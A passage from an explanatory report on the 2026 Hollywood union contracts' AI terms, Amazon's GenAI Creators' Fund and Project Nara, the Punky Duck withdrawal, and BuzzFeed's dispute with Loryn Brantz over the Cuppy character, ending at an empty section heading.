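The union also narrowed a 2023 exception that lets producers alter a performance without new consent if it stays "substantially as scripted". Before, a producer could in theory have rewritten the script after the shoot, used AI to make the actor say the new line, and claimed that the change was as scripted. Now the script must be one that the performer received by the last day of shooting the scene. If an actor agreed to say "I'll stay" and the finished episode has the character say "I'm leaving", the actor has a much better case. The clarification doesn't help with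 a changed facial expression, which the script may never have described.

A production that licenses an existing replica from a performer must now pay at least a day performer's rate, plus residuals whenever a human would have earned them for the same work. Without a minimum, a performer with little bargaining power could have been paid very little.

For productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027, a producer will also need the actor's consent to make a replica speak another language. Amazon's AI dubs of Japanese animation would probably have been legal under this rule too, because it protects actors whose own performances a producer translates with a replica. The complaint about *Banana Fish* came from voice actors who had not been hired for the English version.

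During a strike, a producer can't use a performer's replica for work that requires consent and that the performer could refuse to do. Without this clause, a studio could have collected replicas for years and kept filming with them while the actors picketed. A studio could still make small alterations that don't require consent. The clause covers only replicas, so separate rules on Synthetics would apply if a studio wanted to replace strikers with invented characters.

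Producers must also limit access to replicas to people with a legitimate business need. They remain responsible for any replica they transfer to another company, unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner accepts the same obligations in writing. They may not use replicas to show child performers nude or in simulated sex.

### What the writers won on training

The writers' new AI terms are much shorter. The guild kept everything it won in 2023, including the twice-yearly meetings about how each company uses AI, and added one paragraph about training. Under the text in WGA (2026), a studio must notify the guild in writing when it licenses scripts for training certain AI systems. If the guild asks, the studio must meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

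Under this paragraph of the contract, the guild can ask for money, but the studio doesn't have to pay any. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) describes payment for training as a key demand that the guild failed to win, and adds that the contract doesn't forbid studios from training AI on writers' work. The paragraph also sets no deadline for the notice, so a studio could apparently sign the licence first and tell the guild afterwards.

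The studios refused to share revenue from public AI models with any of the unions. They argued that they hadn't yet worked out how to make steady money from licensing to these models, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. They had made the same argument against the Tilly tax. Disney's planned partnership with OpenAI, for example, had recently collapsed when OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora. If licensing becomes profitable in 2027, the writers may have to wait until 2030 to bargain for a guaranteed share.

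The duty to notify applies only if the studio licenses the scripts to a company that it isn't affiliated with, receives compensation, and knows that they will train a commercial system open to the public. The actors won a nearly identical clause for recorded performances. These conditions exclude a good deal of what a company like Amazon could do:

| What Amazon MGM Studios might do with its scripts | Must it notify the guild? |
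|---|---|
| Sell an outside AI company the right to train a public chatbot on them | Yes |
| License them to Amazon Web Services to train a model | No, because the two are affiliated |
| Train its own private writing tool on them | No, because it licenses nothing to an outsider |
| License them to an outside company for a tool that only Amazon can use | No, because the tool is not open to the public |
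| Give them to an outside AI company for nothing | No, because it receives no compensation |

All of these cases are hypothetical. The guild could still ask about them at the twice-yearly meetings, and writers who kept certain rights in their scripts can still go to court. But the clause gives the guild the least information about Amazon. A studio without a technology business would have to use outside companies for most AI training, and might then have to notify the guild. Amazon, which owns one of the world's largest cloud businesses, can do much more of the training itself.

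The WGA's summary also describes the new rule slightly more broadly than the contract does. The summary says the rule covers scripts "or the produced projects based on those scripts", but the contract refers only to "literary material". A studio that licensed a finished film for training, but not the screenplay, might argue that it owed no notice. The guild would say that the film contains the screenplay. It may have to make that argument, because the summary says that the contract's wording prevails where the two differ.

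The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* concluded that licensing writers' work for AI training would become "slightly more onerous", which seems about right.

A staffing rule elsewhere in the contract may protect more writing jobs than the AI paragraph does. High-budget streaming series generally have to employ two writers during production, in addition to the showrunner. From January 2027, the rule will also cover series whose writers' room overlaps with filming by up to three weeks. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it requires a specific number of human writers, unlike Cheng's promise to "always use human writers".

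### The directors and the voice actors

The Directors Guild of America (DGA) reached its deal on 9 June. On 26 June it announced that members had ratified the deal "overwhelmingly", but gave no figures (DGA, 2026). The guild renewed its 2023 rule that a person must do its members' work. Directors also gained control over AI-generated footage made for their productions, and studios negotiating a director's employment must tell the director whether and how they plan to use AI. Employers will pay for a training programme. The law firm Jackson Lewis says in *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* that studios will also have to be more open about licensing directors' work for AI training.

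Of the three unions, the directors came closest to making one of Amazon's assurances binding. Cheng had promised that artists would be in charge of the creative process, and the directors' contract now gives the person who directs a union production control over AI footage. Writers and actors won no similar control over how a studio uses AI on the rest of a production.

Voice actors in television animation bargain separately. In October they voted on a new deal with annual pay rises and expanded AI protections (Lang, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*). They had approved it by the end of the month (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

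### Bargaining or legislation

At a labour summit in Washington on 26 March, Crabtree-Ireland called collective bargaining "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI. His union's record supports his claim that bargaining is faster than legislation. The union won consent rules for replicas in 2023 and had fixed several weaknesses in them by June 2026. Meanwhile, he was still urging Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give everyone in the United States ownership of their voice and likeness.

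He had good reason to ask for both, because a contract binds only the companies that sign it. SAG-AFTRA can use the contract to take Amazon to arbitration over a Synthetic, but it can't do the same with ByteDance, the maker of Seedance. Only a law or a court can protect actors from companies that never employ them. A law would also cover people who don't belong to a union.

The four-year term weakens the argument about speed. Crabtree-Ireland told AFP, in *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026), that members were still very worried because the tools had "advanced so much in the last three years". The new contract has to last a year longer than that. The studios proposed the extra year, and SAG-AFTRA says it agreed only after they made it worthwhile. The writers accepted it in exchange for money for their health fund, according to WGAE's *2026 MBA Contract Changes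 FAQ*.

The actors can partly address this by bargaining over Synthetics again each time a producer proposes one. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a partner at the law firm Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that this allows discussion "in real time on real projects" and prepares the ground for firmer rules next time. The lack of a definition for "significant additional value" also has some advantages for the union, because a cautious studio lawyer may advise against testing it. "That uncertainty is itself a deterrent," Crabtree-Ireland said. It will deter a small producer more than a company of Amazon's size, which can afford to lose an arbitration to find the limit.

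He told AFP that the rule was "a very strong disincentive", though not a complete ban.

### The critics

Chuck Slavin, a background actor who ran against Sean Astin for the SAG-AFTRA presidency in 2025, criticized the union's 2026 deal with the major studios. He said in the Miami Herald's *SAG-AFTRA members approve deal with major studios* that the deal "normalizes the use of AI replicas and synthetic performers" instead of "drawing a firm line" to protect human performers and their jobs.

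Slavin is right that the contract describes the circumstances in which a producer may use an AI character, and a studio will read that partly as permission. The union replies that studios had more freedom under the 2023 contract, which only required them to give notice and bargain. TheWrap thought that no union could have negotiated an outright ban. Slavin's objection is stronger for extras like himself. The new test works well for a named role with lines, where the union can easily see that a human is missing, but it is much less clear that the test protects an extra in a crowd of hundreds.

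The World Socialist Web Site attacked both unions more broadly. In April, *Writers Guild of America suddenly announces new contract with studios* (Wells, 2026) called the writers' early deal a "preemptive capitulation". In June, *Why the Hollywood unions actually "didn't put up a fight" this year* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026) claimed that the unions had "abjectly surrendered" because their leaders act as extensions of management. It was responding to a *Hollywood Reporter* article that attributed the quiet year to lost jobs, the unions' need for health funding and new leaders on both sides. The site argued that hard times were a reason to fight and that the unions had used them as an excuse not to.

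The unions' defenders can argue that many members had little work to withhold because film employment was already so low. A long strike would also have further drained the writers' health fund, which was close to insolvency, because employers pay into it when writers earn. The deal is worth a projected $321 million in additional contributions to the fund. The long strikes of 2023 didn't win a ban on AI either. The socialists offer no evidence that a strike would have succeeded in 2026, though these points don't prove that it would have failed.

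They have a better case on what the unions gave up. The writers got no payment for AI training and can't easily reopen the question before 2030. The health money also came with stricter conditions. In July 2027, the yearly earnings a writer needs for coverage will rise from $46,759 under the old contract to $53,773. If AI shortens writers' jobs, as it could at a studio that uses it to write first drafts, more writers will earn too little to qualify.

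Before the deals, the World Socialist Web Site also objected that consent rules leave each performer "to negotiate alone with management". That is still true of scans, but the union now bargains over Synthetics and can take disputes about them to arbitration.

The WGA also had a dispute with its own staff during the talks. Employees of its western branch went on strike in mid-February over what they called unfair labour practices and bad-faith bargaining, and the guild had to cancel its Los Angeles awards show. According to Davies, the staff wanted higher pay and protections against AI, much as the writers did. NPR's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026) reported that striking employees said they had lost their health insurance. The strike was embarrassing because critics could easily compare the guild to the studios, though it doesn't show whether the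 writers' contract was good.

The press does not seem to have covered any organised "no" campaign against either contract. The socialists urged workers to form committees independent of their unions, and Slavin spoke for himself. In 2023, by contrast, Fortune reported that AI was the main cause of dissent during the actors' vote. AP wrote that in 2026 a walkout "never seemed to be in the cards".

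Although 91 percent of those who voted approved the contract, yes votes came from only about 18 percent of eligible members, compared with 30 percent in 2023. Opposition shrank proportionally more, from about 8 percent of eligible members to under 2 percent. Some of those who opposed the AI terms in 2023 may have decided the new ones were good enough. Others may have left the business or stopped expecting a vote to change anything.

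## Punky Duck and the animators' protest

On 27 May 2026, while SAG-AFTRA members were still voting on their contract, Amazon announced three animated series that it would make with generative AI. Two days later Jorge R. Gutierrez, the best known of the creators, pulled out of his series, *Punky Duck*, after an angry response online. Artists and animators were among the angriest. Their union contract gave them less protection against AI than writers or actors had.

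### The GenAI Creators' Fund

The series came out of the GenAI Creators' Fund, which Amazon MGM Studios and Amazon Web Services launched that day at AI on the Lot, an annual conference in Los Angeles. According to TV Technology's *Amazon MGM Studios, AWS Launch the GenAI Creators’ Fund*, the fund helps professional filmmakers develop ways of working with generative AI. It also gives grants for shorts and trial pieces to creators who have large online audiences but no professional tools, and lets startups test their production software with Amazon's experts. Amazon hasn't said how large the grants are.

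*Punky Duck* was to follow a punk duck and his friend Smiley Cat through a Los Angeles full of alien invasions and telenovela-style family drama. Gutierrez had created *El Tigre* for Nickelodeon and *Maya and the Three* for Netflix, and directed the animated film *The Book of Life*. BuzzFeed Studios is making *Cupcake & Friends*, about a sleepover. *Love, Diana Music Hunters*, about K-pop musicians in space, is based on a YouTube child star. Albie Hecht, a former Nickelodeon executive now at the children's media company pocket.watch, created it.

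Amazon chose the three after a trial of its AI production platform, Project Nara. The creators had eight weeks to produce an animated short, according to Masunaga. The Decoder's *Amazon builds its own AI production platform*, drawing on Cheng's interview with *Variety*, reports that each team had five weeks to make its pilot. Both figures could be right if the five weeks of production were part of a longer trial, but Amazon hasn't explained the difference. Gutierrez said his series took two months from first pitch to approval.

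Even eight weeks is very quick for animation, but Amazon has not published how long the shorts are, how many people worked on them or how many it turned down. The trial therefore shows that the teams could quickly make shorts Amazon liked, but not how many artists a full season would need.

### How Project Nara works

Project Nara is an online workspace where team members can generate video, edit it and comment on each other's work. Only Amazon MGM Studios and the fund's creators can use it. It connects to programs that professionals already have: Maya and Blender for building and animating 3D characters, Nuke for combining the layers of a shot, the game engine Unreal, and Adobe's design and editing software.

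AI agents, which can carry out a task in several steps, link these programs to a collection of AI models. Nara sends each task to whichever model should do it best. Some of the models are video generators from outside companies. Others are Amazon's own, which it trained on the studio's "existing IP" (intellectual property).

An artist who needs a shot of a duck running from a robot could design the duck and build the street in Blender, then use Nara to generate the chase. One model might generate the movement and another correct a beak that changed shape halfway through. The agents are supposed to keep the duck's appearance consistent with earlier shots. This is the "last mile" that Cheng described in February. He told *Variety* that one of creators' biggest complaints is that AI "will not do what you want it to do", and said companies had built the current generators for social media.

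Nara also keeps a record of where material came from and what people contributed. Creative Tech Orbit's *Amazon Exec Advocates for “AI Assisted” Tax Incentives, Reveals Greenlit Projects* reports Cheng's explanation that Amazon needs proof of human input to copyright the result, much the same reason he gave Axios in March. The record could also help check his assurance that people drive the creative process, since it might show who designed a character and how often an artist overruled the software. But Amazon controls the record and hasn't offered to show it to a union. It also hasn't said whether the record covers the artwork that outside companies used to train their models.

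Amazon has a much better claim to train its own models on films it owns than on films scraped from the internet, but the artists who drew its characters years ago did not agree to that use. If the "existing IP" includes scripts, Amazon has already trained a private tool on writers' work from its own library, which their 2026 contract lets it do without notifying the guild. Amazon also advertises "compounding intelligence," which it says makes each production faster than the one before, but it hasn't explained whether that means training on the work of the artists who use Nara.

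Cheng told *Variety* that all three series involve human actors and voice talent. BuzzFeed said people would develop the writing, storytelling and animation, with AI as "a creation tool", according to *‘Good Advice Cupcake’ Creator Loryn Brantz Condemns BuzzFeed’s AI Animation Plans*, an article on the animation news site Cartoon Brew. The site's earlier report, *Amazon Unveils Its First GenAI Animation Projects*, lists what Amazon wants creators to use AI for, including previsualisation and "asset generation". Assets are the characters, props and backgrounds of a scene, which designers and background painters normally make. These accounts are therefore more reassuring for writers and voice actors than for background painters.

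BuzzFeed compared its plan to Disney's adoption of Xerox technology, which it said had made "inbetweening" (drawing the frames between an animator's key poses) easier. But Disney used the Xerox process mainly to copy finished drawings onto transparent sheets, which inkers had done by hand. The animators kept their jobs, but the studio needed far fewer inkers.

### From launch to withdrawal

On Wednesday 27 May, a delighted Gutierrez told the conference that working with the tools was "like you have sex, and then someone hands you the baby". He also said that "the secret sauce is humans" and that bad AI work would make original work stand out. The audience, which Creative Tech Orbit describes as mostly AI enthusiasts and people with a stake in the business, had applauded Cheng's opening speech.

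Fans and fellow artists started criticising Gutierrez within hours. Somebody edited his Wikipedia page to call him a "sellout", and he reposted the edit, saying he found it really funny. The same day, Loryn Brantz, who created the cupcake character while working at BuzzFeed, condemned the company for using it without her. In his first defence, Gutierrez told Cartoon Brew that the series was "a big experiment" and that he would be as cautious as possible. He added, "Artists driving tech, and not the other way around, is my goal."

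On Thursday he wrote that many people were happy for him and many were "really angry", and that he would leave the comments open so they could "get it all out". He also warned that he would report death threats, including any against his wife, Sandra, and their son. Bleeding Cool's *Jorge R. Gutierrez Cutting Ties with Amazon/AI Animation Program* reproduces the post.

On Friday 29 May he wrote, "I have decided to drop out of the AI program at Amazon," and said he would not make a *Punky Duck* series. He had wanted to show artists "driving this new tech". He apologised to the people he had upset and promised to do better.

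Lang noted that Gutierrez's announcement did not give a reason. *Amazon’s AI-Generated Animated Series Canceled After Relentless Derision* quotes a separate post in which he wrote that "the racist stuff and the attack on my kid were too much". Some users accused him of inventing the abuse to distract from his mistake. He also thanked his critics for information he was "digesting wholeheartedly" and said he understood the concern about using AI in animation. The arguments may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted to protect his family, or both.

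Amazon did not immediately reply to reporters. A spokesperson later told Masunaga that the company respected Gutierrez's decision and his "incredible talent", and was still excited about "the innovative work moving forward" at the studio and the fund. The statement did not address any of the objections.

### What people objected to

Many critics were worried about jobs. The Los Angeles Times report *Jorge Gutierrez faces backlash over use of AI in ‘Punky Duck’* said that fans pointed to work AI was already changing, from storyboarding to production design. Supporters of AI hardly dispute this. Gizmodo (2026), summarising *The Hollywood Reporter*'s account of the industry's case, wrote that a scene that had needed tens of people might need only a handful. Supporters see that as a way to make more shows, as Cheng does, and to let in newcomers who could never afford a team, but animators on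 the larger teams have good reason to fear being laid off.

Billy West, a well-known voice actor, objected to how AI models are trained. He described AI as the work of "millions of artists and wordsmiths all thrown in a blender" and told Gutierrez that using it made him "a soul stealer, a grave robber of sorts". He added that Gutierrez had a far greater gift to share. Amazon can only partly answer his objection. Its own models were trained on material it owns, but Nara also uses outside models, and Amazon has not published what those were trained on.

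People also thought the work looked bad. Cartoon Brew cited Amazon's promotional images for the fund as examples of poor AI output. That is a fair complaint about the images, but nobody had seen an episode, and the series could still be good. Quality is also the objection most likely to fade as the models improve, though better models would not make artists any happier about losing their jobs to them. Cartoon Brew also mentioned the technology's harm to the environment.

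Much of the anger was aimed at Gutierrez personally, because fans knew him for defending artists and for films and series with a handmade look, rooted in Mexican culture. He had posted memes mocking AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and had called it a "mutant AI cockroach". Guillermo del Toro, who produced his film *The Book of Life*, is one of the technology's fiercest critics in Hollywood. Hecht and BuzzFeed had no such reputation to lose, and Cartoon Brew wrote that it was "hardly surprising" to see content farms and former studio executives take up the tools. Some critics feared that a respected artist would make AI acceptable to other studios. That is a more serious charge than hypocrisy because it would apply even if *Punky Duck* turned out well.

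### The case for accepting

Gutierrez had spent more than a decade trying to get *The Book of Life* approved, and several large animation studios had rejected it. He had been developing projects at most of the old studios for years when Amazon approved an original idea of his in two months. "Taking a chance on an original feels like a miracle these days!" he told Cartoon Brew. After waiting that long for one film, someone might reasonably prefer a series made partly with AI to another unmade one. The series would also have employed at least some artists and voice actors.

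His argument about control is also worth taking seriously, because Amazon was going to build Nara whether or not he joined, and the fund was partly meant to collect feedback from users. An experienced animator in the trial could have told the engineers which tasks artists wanted to keep. He told the Los Angeles Times that the experiment might not work and that he would be as ethical as possible.

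He could advise Amazon but had no known power to make it follow his advice. Nothing published suggests that his agreement let him limit the use of AI on later series or set a minimum number of artists on his own series. Amazon could have used his feedback to make a tool that needed fewer animators. His critics could accept that he was sincere and still think he had misjudged who would be in control.

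### Who was protesting

Graphika, a company that tracks online networks, published a short analysis of the protest, *Reactionary Fandoms Post Outrage at Amazon MGM Studios’ AI-Assisted Animation Program* (2026). It attributes the protest to "reactionary fandoms and animation-focused communities" on seven platforms, including X, Instagram, TikTok and Reddit. The posts portrayed the fund as a threat to human animators, and some accused Gutierrez of betraying other artists.

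Graphika says that it generally maps communities by how accounts interact as well as what they post, follows how a story spreads between them, and looks for signs of coordination. That is a sensible way to distinguish a spontaneous reaction from an organized campaign. But its published analysis of the Amazon protest includes no count of posts or accounts and reports no evidence of fake or coordinated accounts. It also doesn't define "reactionary fandoms", which might refer to politics or only to fans who react quickly.

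The analysis also does not separate working animators from cartoon viewers, though "animation-focused communities" could include both. The distinction matters to Amazon's critics because a studio can dismiss angry fans more easily than the people it needs to hire.

It gives two view counts, 52,400 for Brantz's Instagram post and 4.1 million for Gutierrez's withdrawal on X. Activity peaked on 29 May, the day Gutierrez left, so some of the busiest discussion was about his departure and could not have caused it. The counts also include supporters, reporters and people who scrolled past.

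Graphika sells monitoring to large companies, including media and entertainment businesses, and the page ends by inviting readers to see how its service could help their teams. The company therefore has a commercial reason to present online anger as something studios should pay to monitor. Its analysis may still be right, and press reports broadly agree with its timeline, but the analysis can't show how many people protested or how many of them work in animation.

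### The Animation Guild's contract

The Animation Guild, a local branch of the entertainment crafts union IATSE, represents around 5,000 people in the business, according to Screen Daily. No public statement by the guild about Amazon's fund has come to light. The guild had publicly criticised Disney's agreement to license its characters to OpenAI, warning about the consequences for its members and for families who trust Disney, Cartoon Brew reported, so its apparent silence on Amazon is hard to explain.

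The Animation Guild's members had made AI their top priority for the 2024 contract talks, according to *The Animation Guild Releases GenAI Study*. The resulting contract required studios to notify and consult the guild before using generative AI. It did not give members the right to refuse to use AI or to keep their work out of training data, according to *The Animation Guild Unveils New Contract Terms*.

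| | Writers | Screen actors | Animators |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the worker say no? | Yes, to writing with AI, but not to rewriting AI text | Yes, to a digital replica, but may lose the job | No right to refuse to use AI |
| What must a studio do before AI takes over some of the work? | Disclose AI text that it gives to a writer, and pay as if the text did not exist | Notify the union, bargain and justify a synthetic performer | Notify and consult |
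| Can they stop training on their work? | No, but the guild gets notice of some licences | No, but the union gets notice of some licences | No |

Three members of the guild's negotiating committee said they would vote against the deal because its AI terms were too weak, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Animation Guild board defends contract deal as some members critique AI terms* (2024). The guild's board defended the deal by pointing to its AI safeguards and pay terms, including a 7 percent rise in minimum pay in the first year and 25 percent for writers. In a statement in Animation Magazine (2024), the board called the contract a balance of "progress with leverage". Members approved it with 76.1 percent of the vote.

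The voice actors on the same cartoon have stronger rights. Under the contract in force when Amazon announced the fund, a producer who used a synthetic voice instead of an actor had to notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain over payment. A producer who typed an actor's name into a voice generator also needed that actor's consent, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Summary of the Tentative 2023 Television Animation Agreement* (2024). Reports of the Animation Guild's terms mention no similar requirement for a producer who types in an artist's name to imitate a drawing style.

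Part of the reason is that a voice or a face identifies a person, so a union can write a rule requiring consent to use it. An animator puts years of skill into how a duck walks, but the duck doesn't look like the animator, and copyright doesn't protect a style. The actors' 2026 rules on synthetic performers cover only characters that look like real people, so they don't help animators either. Writers are protected in a different way, by fees for a particular draft. Studios usually pay animation artists for their time, so if software does half of a job, the artist can still earn the full weekly rate but work fewer weeks.

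After the vote, Steve Kaplan, the guild's business representative, acknowledged that members wanted more done about generative AI. He promised to lobby for legislation and for tax incentives for human-made work, according to TheWrap's *Animation Guild Ratifies New Contract With Studios and Streamers*. Cheng wants such incentives for AI-assisted work, so the guild and Amazon may compete for the same public money. The guild's contract expires in 2027, three years before the actors' and writers' new deals, so animators can bargain again sooner.

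### Why the pressure worked on Gutierrez

No union contract gave anyone the power to stop *Punky Duck*. Even if the Animation Guild's agreement covered the series, which nobody has confirmed, Amazon could have notified the guild, listened to its objections and continued. The protesters only had to persuade one man to leave, and he cared what other artists thought of him. He was also developing a Speedy Gonzales film at Warner Bros. and would presumably need animators willing to work with him on it.

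The same pressure had much less effect on the companies. BuzzFeed told Brantz that her opposition could not decide what it did with a character it owned, and the other two series stayed in the fund. Public anger works best on people with a reputation among artists, so it may drive the people most likely to argue for artists out of these projects. A contract takes longer to get, but it also applies to producers who don't care about public anger.

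The threats make it harder to call the result a victory for the arguments against AI. Tangermann quotes one Reddit user who was glad Gutierrez had left but hated that people had threatened him. Many other critics may have felt the same. A union also cannot plan a campaign around strangers it doesn't control.

*Punky Duck* may still be made. Several headlines called it cancelled, but Gutierrez said only that he would not make it. 80 Level's *Jorge R. Gutierrez Drops Out of Amazon's GenAI Creators' Fund Program* asked whether someone else might take over. Amazon has not publicly answered, and the terms of its agreement with Gutierrez are private.

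### The autumn of 2026

No premiere of *Cupcake & Friends* or *Love, Diana Music Hunters* had been reported by early December. Project Nara was still in beta in June, and Amazon does not appear to have announced a wider release or a second group of series from the fund since then. This could mean the projects are in trouble, or only that the teams are still working, since making a short in eight weeks does not imply that a whole season would be finished by Christmas.

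Amazon remained enthusiastic about AI. In September Kelly Day, Prime Video's head of international, told a television convention in London that AI was the industry's next shift and "the biggest yet" (Priestley, 2026, *Prime Video exec sets out vision for AI in the creative industries*). In late October Prime Video was streaming worldwide *Castle Walls*, a two-part melodrama from the Turkish company Ay Yapım. *Amazon's First AI-Made TV Show; Netflix's Next Film Boss* (Brower, 2026) called Prime Video the first major streaming platform to distribute a fully AI-generated series. "Fully" may be too strong, since *Amazon Has TV's First Fully AI-Made Series. There's No Going Back* (Barmack, 2026) reports that AI did "much of the visual work".

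*Castle Walls* was not one of the fund's three series, and Ay Yapım presumably made it without Nara, which Amazon reserves for itself and the fund's creators. Read most naturally, Cheng's promise to "always use human writers, actors, directors" does not cover the series either, because another company produced it. Amazon can therefore put AI-made series on Prime Video without waiting for its own platform or negotiating with an American union. It has already bought a second Ay Yapım production, an AI-generated film based on the crime series *Çukur*.

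## Who has the final say: the Good Advice Cupcake and Artificial

Jorge Gutierrez was able to leave *Punky Duck*, one of Amazon's three AI series, when he no longer wanted to work on it. Loryn Brantz, whose Good Advice Cupcake is the basis of another, could not take the character with her because BuzzFeed says it owns the rights. Three weeks later, news broke that Amazon MGM Studios would not release *Artificial*, a film it had paid for and that the director Luca Guadagnino had nearly finished.

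Amazon's assurances that creators stay in charge leave open what they are in charge of. A creator can have control over one of these decisions and none over the others:

| Kind of control | Example | What Amazon has promised |
|---|---|---|
| Daily creative choices | How frightened a character looks in a scene | People will drive the creative process |
| Whether to use AI at all | Whether to paint a background or generate it | Nothing |
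| Whether to release the work | Whether the public can see the finished film | Nothing |

Albert Cheng gave an assurance that artists would drive "every aspect" of storytelling, which on a generous reading could include the choice of tools. But creators join his programme to work with AI, so in practice anyone who objects to AI has to stay out.

### Brantz's appeal to BuzzFeed

Brantz, an author and illustrator, created the Good Advice Cupcake, or Cuppy, while working at the internet media company BuzzFeed, which turned the character into a web series. She says she based Cuppy on her own personality.

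Cartoon Brew published her account in full. She wrote that BuzzFeed repeatedly assured her it would never do anything with Cuppy without her input. It offered her "no legal options" and insisted that she would never need them. Then someone leaked to her that talks about the character were under way. She pleaded with the chief executive, Jonah Peretti, not to go ahead. "Instead, he tried to talk me into signing an NDA [non-disclosure agreement]," she wrote. She refused, and after Amazon announced the series, she called for a boycott of BuzzFeed and of AI-produced animation.

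The A.V. Club's *Web series creator reasonably disgusted that her show was sold to Amazon* treats the request as an attempt to silence her. It may have been, but companies also routinely ask outsiders to sign such agreements before discussing an unannounced project. Either way, signing could have made it legally risky for her to protest in public.

BuzzFeed replied that it would have loved Brantz to be involved, but that she was "categorically opposed to the use of AI in all its forms". Its statement did not mention the non-disclosure agreement or the promises she described. Brantz called the reply "very misleading", according to C21Media's *Cuppy creator slams BuzzFeed Studios over Amazon AI animation based on character*. She was also offended that someone who had never worked in animation had lectured her about Disney's Xerox machines.

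The two accounts are largely compatible. BuzzFeed may well have invited her to work on the series while she was asking it not to use AI for it. Taking part might have given her some influence over the writing or the character's expressions, but she wanted a say in whether to use AI, and BuzzFeed treated that decision as its own.

Amazon does not appear to have answered Brantz directly. On the day of the announcement, Albert Cheng told *Variety*, "we're human-centric," and said the tools were meant to "empower human creativity". The A.V. Club wrote that Amazon had abandoned that ideal before it announced the series. That is a fair criticism of the spirit of Cheng's remark, but Amazon can keep its promise about people driving the process without involving Brantz if BuzzFeed, which brought *Cupcake & Friends* to Amazon, hires human writers and animators.

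### How work made for hire works

Under US copyright law, the person who creates a work is normally its author and first owner. Work made for hire is the main exception. For a character like Cuppy, a court would go through roughly these steps:

1. Was the creator an employee? The job title alone doesn't decide this. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a dispute over a statue, the Supreme Court considered such things as who supplied the tools and workplace, who controlled the working hours, and whether the hiring side paid employee benefits. The sculptor had worked in his own studio with his own tools, so the court treated him as an independent contractor.

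2. Was creating the work part of the job? An illustrator employed to invent characters is doing her job when she draws a cupcake. An accountant at the same company who draws one at home on a Sunday probably isn't.

3. If the answer to both is yes, the employer is the legal author from the beginning. The employee doesn't need to sign the copyright over, because she never owned it. She keeps rights in the work only if both sides sign a document that says so.

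4. If the creator was a freelancer, the client becomes the legal author only when the work falls into one of nine categories and both sides sign a document calling it a work made for hire. Contributions to a film or other audiovisual work are one of the categories. Otherwise the freelancer owns the copyright until she signs it away.

An employer that owns a character can adapt it, license it to another company and decide how to animate it. Copyright law gives the employee who created it no veto and no share of the income. An author who signs away a copyright can generally reclaim it after 35 years, but this right doesn't apply to a work made for hire.

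### Who owned the cupcake

The public evidence favours BuzzFeed. Its statement says Brantz was one of the people who brought Cuppy to life "while employed full time at BuzzFeed", and C21Media reports that the character came out of the company's Animation Lab. The Webby Awards' *BuzzFeed's "The Good Advice Cupcake Show"* credits Brantz as creator, which recognises that she had the idea but doesn't make her the owner. It also names her as one of three writers and lists BuzzFeed as her company and as the entrant.

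In her published statements, Brantz calls Cuppy "my character" but does not claim to own the copyright. Her complaint that BuzzFeed offered her no legal options suggests she had no written agreement reserving any rights.

But neither her employment contract nor a full history of the character is public. If she drew Cuppy before joining BuzzFeed, or outside her duties there, she might own the original drawings even if the company owns the web series. BuzzFeed's claim is probably right, but no court has ruled on it.

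The promises Brantz remembers would not change who owns the copyright, because copyright can only be transferred in a signed document. They might support a separate claim for breaking a promise, if she could prove what BuzzFeed said. But a promise of "input" is weaker than a promise to obtain her consent, and BuzzFeed could argue that it offered her input when it invited her to take part. She could answer that the company had started talks without telling her.

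BuzzFeed also argued that one person's opposition should not deny "the many other talented creators" their work. Several people did help create the web series. Creative Bloq's *KPop Demon Hunters fans are fuming over Amazon's AI animation mockbuster* (2026) credits an animator and voice actor with adapting Brantz's character, and the Webby list includes a director and two animators. Giving only the original creator a veto would leave out people who had helped make Cuppy popular. But none of them had a veto either, so BuzzFeed's argument is stronger against giving Brantz sole control than for leaving the whole decision to BuzzFeed.

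### What a film writer would have kept

Film studios, too, usually own the scripts they commission as works made for hire. The WGA has won back some of the rights that copyright law gives the studio. These "separated rights" go to writers of original material.

A film writer with these rights can generally publish a book based on the script, and can put on a stage version if the studio doesn't do so within a set period. The studio must pay the writer for sequels and offer the writer the first rewrite of an original screenplay. If it never makes the film, the writer can eventually try to buy the script back.

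Suppose Brantz had written Cuppy's story as an original film under the WGA contract, and the studio later decided to make an AI-animated sequel. She would receive a payment for the sequel and might publish a Cuppy book of her own. If the studio hired her to write the sequel, it could not require her to use ChatGPT. But she could not stop the studio from making the sequel or animating it with AI.

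The WGA contract would therefore have given her money and some related rights, but not the final say. Those benefits depend on writing, so an illustrator who designed a character but wrote no story would not qualify. The contract also doesn't cover most American animation.

### Nicolas Cage and the AI waiver

A star has more power to refuse AI than an illustrator whose employer owns the character. On 10 October 2026, Nicolas Cage told an audience at New York Comic Con that he had not signed a waiver allowing AI on *Spider-Noir*, his Prime Video series, which Amazon had cancelled in September after one season. He called Amazon "a very AI-friendly company" and himself "not an AI-friendly actor", according to *Variety*'s report, quoted in Slashdot's *Nicolas Cage Didn't Sign Amazon's AI Waiver For 'Spider-Noir'. Series Cancelled* (2026). He invited the audience to "connect those dots" and said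 he would probably not work with the studio again.

Few actors have criticised Amazon over AI as directly as Cage, but it is hard to link his refusal to the cancellation of *Spider-Noir*. The series had 11 Emmy nominations, the most of any Prime Video programme that year, and viewers watched 2.6 billion minutes of it in six weeks. Those figures make the cancellation surprising, although they don't show whether the series earned enough to justify its cost. Cage offered no evidence that Amazon cancelled it because of his refusal.

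He also did not explain what the waiver would have allowed. Amazon may have been asking only for the signed consent that SAG-AFTRA's contract requires for a digital replica, or it may have wanted something broader.

By Cage's account, he refused and still made the first season, so he did control at least some uses of AI in his own performance. But if an actor suspects that refusing could prevent a second season, the right to refuse protects the actor less. Stunt performers, who have far fewer other offers of work, made much the same complaint about consent in 2023.

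### Amazon drops *Artificial*

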